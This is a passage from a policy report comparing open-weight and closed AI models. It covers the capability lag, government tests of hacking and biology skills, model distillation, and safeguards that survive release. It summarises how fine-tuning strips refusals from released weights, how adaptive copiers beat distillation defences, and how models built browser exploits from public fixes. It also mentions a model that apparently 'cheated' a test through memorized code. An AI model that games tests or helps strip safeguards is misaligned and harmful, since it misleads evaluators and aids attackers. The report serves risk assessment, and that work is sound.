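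| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months (June 2026) | Flat |
| Cloutier and colleagues, separate tests for each era | 4.8–6 months (2026) | Shrinking |
| Mozilla, task length | 4.4 months (September 2026) | Shrinking |
| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 4–6 months (2026) | Growing since January 2025 |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 8–10 months (2026) | Growing since January 2025 |
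| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 months (September 2026) | Single estimate |

Part of the disagreement comes from where each trend begins. In yaroslavvb's comparison, the lag peaks with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. On the 17 benchmarks, it is smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, a month later. Almost any later figure therefore looks like progress for open-weight models in the first comparison and like lost ground in the second.

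Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that would produce such swings, in which a frontier company pulls ahead with an advance, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. Epoch AI calls its four-month estimate of the lag slightly larger than the earlier three-month estimate, but this is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval and the two procedures differ. On the general indexes, a steady lag of three to six months fits the evidence better than one that is about to disappear.

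Epoch AI's four-month average covers only the period up to May, so it may already be out of date. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe this score in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

### Matching scores and dangerous abilities

Two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end programming, building the part of a website that users see, The Decoder reported. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it scored about 39%, while some closed models scored close to 90%. An average over many skills cannot show whether an open-weight model has caught up in the few that matter for an attack. For example, Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking.

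Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark. A model's guidance to a novice over weeks of laboratory work is harder to mark than its answer to a multiple-choice question about virology. A model might match frontier models on such questions and still be much worse at guiding a novice, or the reverse.

Researchers also can't tell from the lag between open and closed models when a dangerous capability will first appear. If it requires a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, open-weight models had passed that level by April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but if it requires 180, even Claude Fable 5.2 falls short. To find the threshold, researchers have to test the dangerous skills directly.

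## Direct tests of hacking and biology skills in open-weight models

General benchmarks don't show whether open-weight models have the skills that could do the most harm, so government institutes and private companies have tested hacking directly by giving models practice targets to attack. Biology is harder to test because it would be unsafe to let a novice complete the dangerous work with a model's help.

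### The UK study of hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), with closed ones.

The first part of the study uses 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

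GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places DeepSeek's result lower, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

The second part uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 before stalling. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which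 is seven months older and was already behind the frontier when it was released. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a wide gap in late 2025. On one set of its hacking challenges, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40%, while GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 73.5%.

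AISI treats the results from the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. When a run stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The closed models that the open-weight models matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

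The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker could buy about 71 range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

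### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can (code that uses the flaw to attack a system). The score is based on 16 milestones, starting with triggering the flaw. The most severe is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choice.

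In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5.

One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the whole attack. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten runs. One success in ten runs is compatible with any true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so ten runs are too few to show how reliable Kimi K3 is. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

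Judging by these results, open-weight models still seemed far from being able to build the most severe exploits. That changed in August, when Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, the model trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

After testing GLM-5.2, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 2 that the spread of advanced exploit-building to open-weight models was limited, but it had to revise this view after testing GLM-5.3. In results published on October 30, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 of 16 points on ExploitBench, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Running all 41 tasks cost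 about $679.

These scores put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%, or about 9.2 points, on the same benchmark in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The two institutes used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, also likens the two models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

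Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them rose further than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If developers can't foresee such jumps, defenders will find it harder to prepare early.

### How the lag depends on the skill

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits about four months after Anthropic announced that model. The lag is longer on broader tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The two results agree if the lag is counted back from October, when Epoch AI published the estimate.

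*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular, which used 13 multi-stage attacks drawn from real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began making similar progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In another study, which Clark summarises in a newsletter on 4o4-ai, security professionals helped estimate how long each task would take a human expert. That study found that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind.

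| Test | Open-weight model | Closed comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Tasks with human time estimates | GLM-5 | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |
| Building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | About 4 months |
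| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| Irregular, multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2, the first to show similar progress | Up to about 8 months |

The lag tends to be shorter on self-contained problems and longer when a model has to carry an attack through many stages. Clark suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest.

Finding a flaw is also a different skill from exploiting it, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws, so it is a weaker measure of the ability to find them. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* ranks the models quite differently. Its main score combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of real flaws that the model finds.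 Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6%, Kimi K3 scored 36.9%, and GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, slightly below its predecessor. GLM-5.3 found about 14% of the flaws, compared with 59% for Opus 5. Someone who relied on GLM-5.3 alone would therefore do much better at exploiting flaws that other people had already found than at finding new ones.

### What practice targets can show

The Last Ones has no active defenders or security software, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers built in a route to the end, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems autonomously once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many real organisations presumably have systems like these, but the test can't show how well the model would do against a bank with a security team.

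A failed run doesn't prove that an attacker would fail too. A person working with GLM-5.2 could take over at the step where it stalled, or try other instructions and tools. The set-up also made a large difference in the Japanese tests. In its first run on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute's staff then found that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings that control how the model uses its reasoning and receives its earlier reasoning back, its score rose to 8.34. They point out that attackers can change the settings of an open-weight model freely, so a low score doesn't establish that the model lacks a skill.

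Other features of the tests may make models look more capable than they are. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and models may have seen the solutions during training. In a separate test, which used flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, Irregular found that memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined. A model that has memorized the original program may be able to spot what the researchers changed. It would have no flaw-free original to compare against when searching real software for undiscovered flaws, so the test probably overstates its ability to find them. Memorization would still help an attacker exploit known flaws in systems that nobody has updated.

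ExploitBench also runs V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser. Someone who takes control of V8 has not necessarily broken into the user's computer.

### An attack on a current browser

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 against recent versions of the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update, so attackers can study a fix in the meantime to work out what the flaw is.

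The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours per version and only the information available when that version came out. It produced a working attack for each of the six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. If a user visited a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours to produce.

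The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would need to spend part of that before attacks cost as little as $1,000. Attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on those too. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models. Judging by early benchmark results, they thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November, might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

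Anthropic had earlier studied how well its own closed models could turn fixes for Firefox into exploits. In that study, the median wait between a fix's publication and its release was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved to weekly updates, but an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would still have up to five days to use it.

This interval complicates plans to give defenders early access to frontier models. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Each fix protects users once they install it, but until then attackers may learn from it where the flaw is. Defenders preparing for better hacking models therefore need time to deliver updates as well as to find flaws.

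### Biology

Researchers can run an exploit to see whether it works. Because they cannot ask a novice to make a biological weapon, they measure parts of that work, such as knowledge and the ability to write a laboratory plan.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. On a private test of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, human specialists scored 38%. Models first outscored them in 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the specialists, which implies around 61%. Models' advice on fixing problems in experiments was also up to 90% better on AISI's measure.

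AISI also asked two groups of people without a scientific background to write a plan for a virology procedure. One group could use frontier models and the other only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The ratio between the groups' success rates would be smaller than 4.7. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with AI, and if 30% had, about 67%. The effect is large in either case, but the study measured written plans, and a novice with a good plan may still lack the equipment, materials or practical skill to carry it out.

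The report does not give separate biology results for open-weight models, but their general ability suggests that they have caught up with the models AISI studied. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, after every model in AISI's report. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%. The gap was wider on a harder science test, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83%. An open-weight model from mid-2026 can therefore probably help a novice write a plan at least as well as the models AISI studied could. This would not hold for a model whose developer had removed the relevant biology from its training data.

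GLM-5.2 was also more willing than US models to answer sensitive biology questions, and its answers were more detailed. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result does not show how skilled the model is at biology.

### Absolute level and rank

The lag between open-weight and closed models compares their capabilities, but harm depends on what an attacker can do with a model against the targets that exist at the time. Once an open-weight model is capable enough for a particular attack, closed models can pull a year ahead without making that attack any harder. If the attack requires more than any current model can do, an open-weight model doesn't yet make it possible, even if it is only a week behind the frontier.

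Kimi K3's low rank on The Last Ones can mislead, because an attacker might be satisfied with a tool that worked one time in ten, even though a company would be unlikely to buy it. If the true success rate were 10% and attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Early failures might alert the victim if every attempt targeted the same network, but a criminal who tried 100 similar networks once each would break into ten on average.

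Open-weight models have probably reached a level of hacking skill that matters. The Firefox study is the best evidence because it tested them on current versions of a widely used browser with its protections in place. According to Blanco, Lambert noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. That is some reason to doubt that capability quickly leads to harm, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

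Attacks also require more capable models as defences improve. After Mozilla fixed the second Firefox flaw, anyone using GLM-5.3 for the same attack needed to find a new one. A model's rank does matter here, because defenders with a better model than the attackers can find more flaws first. Open-weight models also help some defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This seems right for organisations that are slow to install updates, because a fix does not protect them until they install it.

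In biology, it is less clear that open-weight models have reached a dangerous level. Models have outscored specialists on written tests and help novices write plans, but the danger probably depends on whether they help people succeed in the laboratory. Unlike a browser attack, a biological attack also requires physical materials, which gives governments a chance to intervene, for example by screening DNA orders, as Toner proposes.

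Verifying future training therefore comes too late to prevent GLM-5.3's hacking skills, but it could still delay the development of a model that can guide a novice through the laboratory work, if none exists yet.

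## Experiments on copying models and on safeguards that survive release

Tests of hacking skill show what an open-weight model can do. They don't show whether its developer could have given it that skill by copying a stronger model, or could have published a useful model without the skill. Researchers have studied both questions in controlled experiments.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher, and the model trained on its outputs the student. The student's developer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. If the developer can check the answers, it discards the wrong ones. It then fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. The penalty for each token is

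loss = −log p,

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. As training reduces this loss, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, as well as the text it produces. If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 35%, the text contains only one of the two words, while the probabilities show that both were reasonable. Most frontier models don't reveal these probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so someone copying a closed model usually has only the text.

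Copying an ability takes fewer resources than discovering it because the student model doesn't have to find the solutions itself. Developers often discover new reasoning skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, and the model learns little from them, whereas a worked answer from a teacher model shows the student a method that works.

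Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the computing cost of distillation into three parts. If a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token, and about three times as many to learn from it, then roughly

cost = 6·N(student)·D(student) + 2·N(teacher)·D(student) + 6·N(teacher)·D(teacher),

where D(student) is the number of tokens the student learns from and D(teacher) is the number used to train the teacher. The first part is for training the student, the second for running the teacher, and the third for training the teacher. Someone who copies an existing model does not pay the third.

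Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^24 operations. Producing 4 billion tokens of answers and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the teacher's total and less than a six-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. However, the student must already be a competent language model. Training it from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the teacher's total. Copying therefore takes far less computation for someone who starts from a good open-weight model than for someone who starts from nothing.

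### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early attempts at copying were less successful than they looked. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse.

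The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the copy 81%. The copies sounded equally confident when they were wrong, and crowd workers often missed the errors. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from its original training and that a small amount of fine-tuning adds little.

Even in 2023, copying a model's ability at a narrow task worked much better than copying its abilities in general. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 on a test of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31. After training on nearly 90,000 varied ChatGPT outputs, the smaller model's score fell to 15. When it was trained instead on 6,000 questions and answers that resembled the test, its score rose to 27.

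Two years later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a student model could also learn to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which had not learned to reason at length, scored 9.3%.

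DeepSeek also trained a similar 32-billion-parameter model without any examples from R1, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. This model scored 47.0%, about 26 points below the student that had learned from R1. The advantage of copying isn't always so large. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the French company Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model, and the copy's average score was only about two points higher.

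A copier may need far fewer than 800,000 examples. For *s1* (2025), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 selected problems with worked answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The model scored 56.7% on the same competition. DeepSeek's student model scored only about 16 points higher with 800 times as many examples, though the comparison is rough because the teachers and starting models differed.

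Later evidence on reasoning contradicts the 2023 results, which suggest that fine-tuning can only draw out what a model already knows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared one of DeepSeek's students with the model it started from, giving both many attempts at each problem. The student still solved more problems than the original model as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that the student had learned ways of reasoning that the original lacked, because the original should have caught up if the student had only become more reliable.

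### What decides whether copying works

The student's own ability matters most, and a student can be either too weak or too strong to benefit. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and found that a better teacher helps only up to a point. Beyond that, the student gets worse because it is too weak to imitate the teacher closely. The researchers call this the capacity gap.

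*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (October 2026) found a similar limit. The teacher was a system that called a small model between 3 and 85 times on each problem. More calls nearly always improved the teacher, but its students' performance showed no clear trend. A student with 1.7 billion parameters stayed below the teacher with every training recipe the researchers tried, while one with 4 billion parameters overtook it.

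A model that is already good at a task may gain nothing from learning from a moderately better one. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned from a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems went from 68.4% to 67.8%. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on successful solutions to hacking challenges from a precursor to the company's closed model o3, but gpt-oss did not improve. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks, and most of its remaining failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

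| Study | Student | Training examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Nearly 90,000 varied ChatGPT outputs | Factual questions | 20 | 15 |
| Gudibande and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | Factual questions | 20 | 27 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 32 billion parameters | 800,000 examples from R1 | AIME 2024 | Not given | 72.6% |
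| *s1* | 32 billion parameters | 1,000 worked answers from Gemini | AIME 2024 | Not given | 56.7% |
| *DistillGuard* | 7 billion parameters | Answers with reasoning | Competition mathematics | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| *DistillGuard* | 7 billion parameters | Answers without reasoning | Competition mathematics | 68.4% | 31.4% |

Narrow tasks are still the easiest to copy. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) had five closed models predict which sentences in a document readers would pay attention to, and combined their scores for 10,000 documents. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these scores, kept 90% of the five models' combined advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best of the five.

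Reasoning seems to transfer better than knowledge. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student beat the version trained by reinforcement learning by 26 points on competition mathematics, but by only 7 on a graduate-level science test. If this pattern extends to dangerous skills, a follower could copy methods of exploiting software more easily than specialist knowledge of pathogens. Nobody has tested that directly, and the failed attempt with gpt-oss shows that copying a hacking skill doesn't always work.

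The examples also have to be varied. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) kept total training fixed at about 200,000 tokens and changed how often the student saw the same material. When each example came up about 12 times, students became worse at answering questions, and the largest student declined most. With nine times as much distinct material, all of them improved. A copier therefore has to send the teacher many different prompts, which gives the company running the teacher more chances to notice.

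### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Students usually end up somewhat below their teachers, as DeepSeek's did, but some overtake them. The 4-billion-parameter student in the October study did, and so did students in some experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, where a few of the students were larger than their teachers.

Busbridge and colleagues also find that ordinary training always matches or beats distillation if the student has enough data and computing power. The amount needed grows with the size of the student. If a developer also has to train the teacher and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is the better choice. Distillation saves money when somebody else has paid for the teacher or when its owner has other uses for it.

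This gives some support to Amodei's view of distillation. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Anthropic has an interest in stopping rivals from copying its models. It also treats copying as the last step, although a developer can keep training a model after distillation. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on its distilled models, and noted that adding some could improve them substantially. A follower could copy a rival to catch up cheaply, then use its own chips to go further.

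The experiments show that a follower's dependence on the frontier can change as the follower improves. A follower with a weak model may gain a lot from copying, while one that has nearly caught up may have to rely more on its own research. If so, slowing the frontier would slow distant followers more than close ones, and the close ones matter most for the length of the lag. The experiments don't measure how much today's followers depend on the frontier, because the largest student had 70 billion parameters and most of the tests were in mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

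A weak model can borrow a stronger model's abilities without any training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares the two models' attempts at the same tasks and turns the differences into written instructions, which the weak model reads while it works. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, these instructions closed 84% of the gap between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the weaker version remained 8.3 times cheaper to run. Like clever prompting, this method leaves no training run for inspectors to find. However, the result covers only one narrow benchmark, and both models come from the same company.

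### Making outputs harder to learn from

If copying is cheap, the owner of a closed model may want to make its answers less useful to copiers. The simplest method is to hide the model's reasoning, and several companies already show users only a summary of it. This looked very effective in *DistillGuard*, where the student model's mathematics score fell from 68.4% to 31.4% after training on answers without reasoning. But a copier would notice such a fall and discard the newly trained model, so the defence denies the copier an improvement but does no lasting damage.

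*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some ability when trained on the reasoning summaries that commercial frontier models provide. It also cites work in which a separate model reconstructs detailed reasoning from a summary and the final answer.

A different approach changes the reasoning that users see. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has the teacher reason normally, then rewrites the result so that it is a poor example to learn from. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters did worse after training on the rewritten text. Telling the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start left students' scores within 3% of normal. Allouah and colleagues tested such a rewriting defence and found that it can make the reasoning much worse for honest users too.

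Allouah and colleagues think most studies test these defences against a copier who is too passive and gives every training example the same weight. An adaptive copier estimates each example's value to the student, v, and weights the example in proportion to e^(ηv), where a larger η makes the copier more selective. The defender multiplies the probability of each possible output by e^(−λv), so that the model rarely writes the most instructive ones, while keeping its outputs close enough to the original model's to satisfy customers.

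On school-level and competition mathematics, adaptive students scored about 50% higher, in relative terms, than passive ones facing the same leading defences. A defence that appeared to limit students to 30%, for example, would let adaptive ones reach about 45%. The researchers also propose a faster defence, which multiplies the teacher's response time by 1.6 instead of 2.9 and works nearly as well against adaptive students. They conclude that strong distillation remains difficult to stop. The adaptive students in these experiments could only reweight answers they already had, and would presumably do better if they could also send new prompts.

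These defences make copying a model more expensive, but copying is very cheap to begin with. Each experiment in *DistillGuard*, from collecting the teacher's answers to testing the student, took about 15 hours on one GPU. A frontier-scale copy would cost far more, but the defences also slow down or degrade the answers for every paying customer.

### Fine-tuning a released model for the worst case

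Copying a model can transfer its safeguards as well as its dangerous skills. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT also learned to decline harmful requests. Such behavior offers little protection once the weights are public, because researchers have repeatedly trained it away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that independent testers have undone even the best safeguards of this type within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, the attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

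Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model, but they also tend to fail after a little fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that models don't store knowledge in a way that lets anyone cut out one capability cleanly after training.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could turn the model into. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train an equivalent model from scratch. They cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology, with web browsing, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

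The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

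The hacking version hardly improved. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that neither version reached the High level. OpenAI released the model.

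The study is a good test of how much fine-tuning adds to a particular model, but it probably understates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had little specialised training data, used simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. The comparison with other open-weight models overstates how much the model adds to what attackers could already do, because the researchers did not fine-tune those other models.

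The results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The hacking version failed mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general, and later models are much better at them. Less than a year afterwards, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated network without any such fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to existing open-weight models. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little.

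### Filtering the training data

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned, a developer might do better to filter dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more data and effort than removing its refusals.

Results so far are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes several experiments in which filtering training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data in several stages, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but they also removed many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data can resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, compared with a few hundred for safeguards that developers add later.

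OpenAI had less encouraging results when it filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. When neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset leaves the model plenty to learn from, so this is evidence against light filtering but weaker evidence about removing a whole subject.

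Filtering seems to work best on entire fields of science or engineering. It does little about general tendencies, such as toxic language, or very narrow scientific topics. Hacking is difficult to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend software, and much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

A filtered model may also be able to look up information that was removed from its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered model a relevant text, it could answer questions about biological threats. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop users from supplying such texts or connecting the model to the web. Human experts search their field better than outsiders do, so a model with little knowledge of biology may be worse at finding and judging sources. Researchers have yet to test this on large models.

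### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also produces only one version of a model. A company that wants to sell a version with virology expertise to vaccine laboratories and publish one without it would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get several versions from one training run. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

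Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. In simplified form, the output of a layer is

output = core + m₁·module₁ + m₂·module₂ + …,

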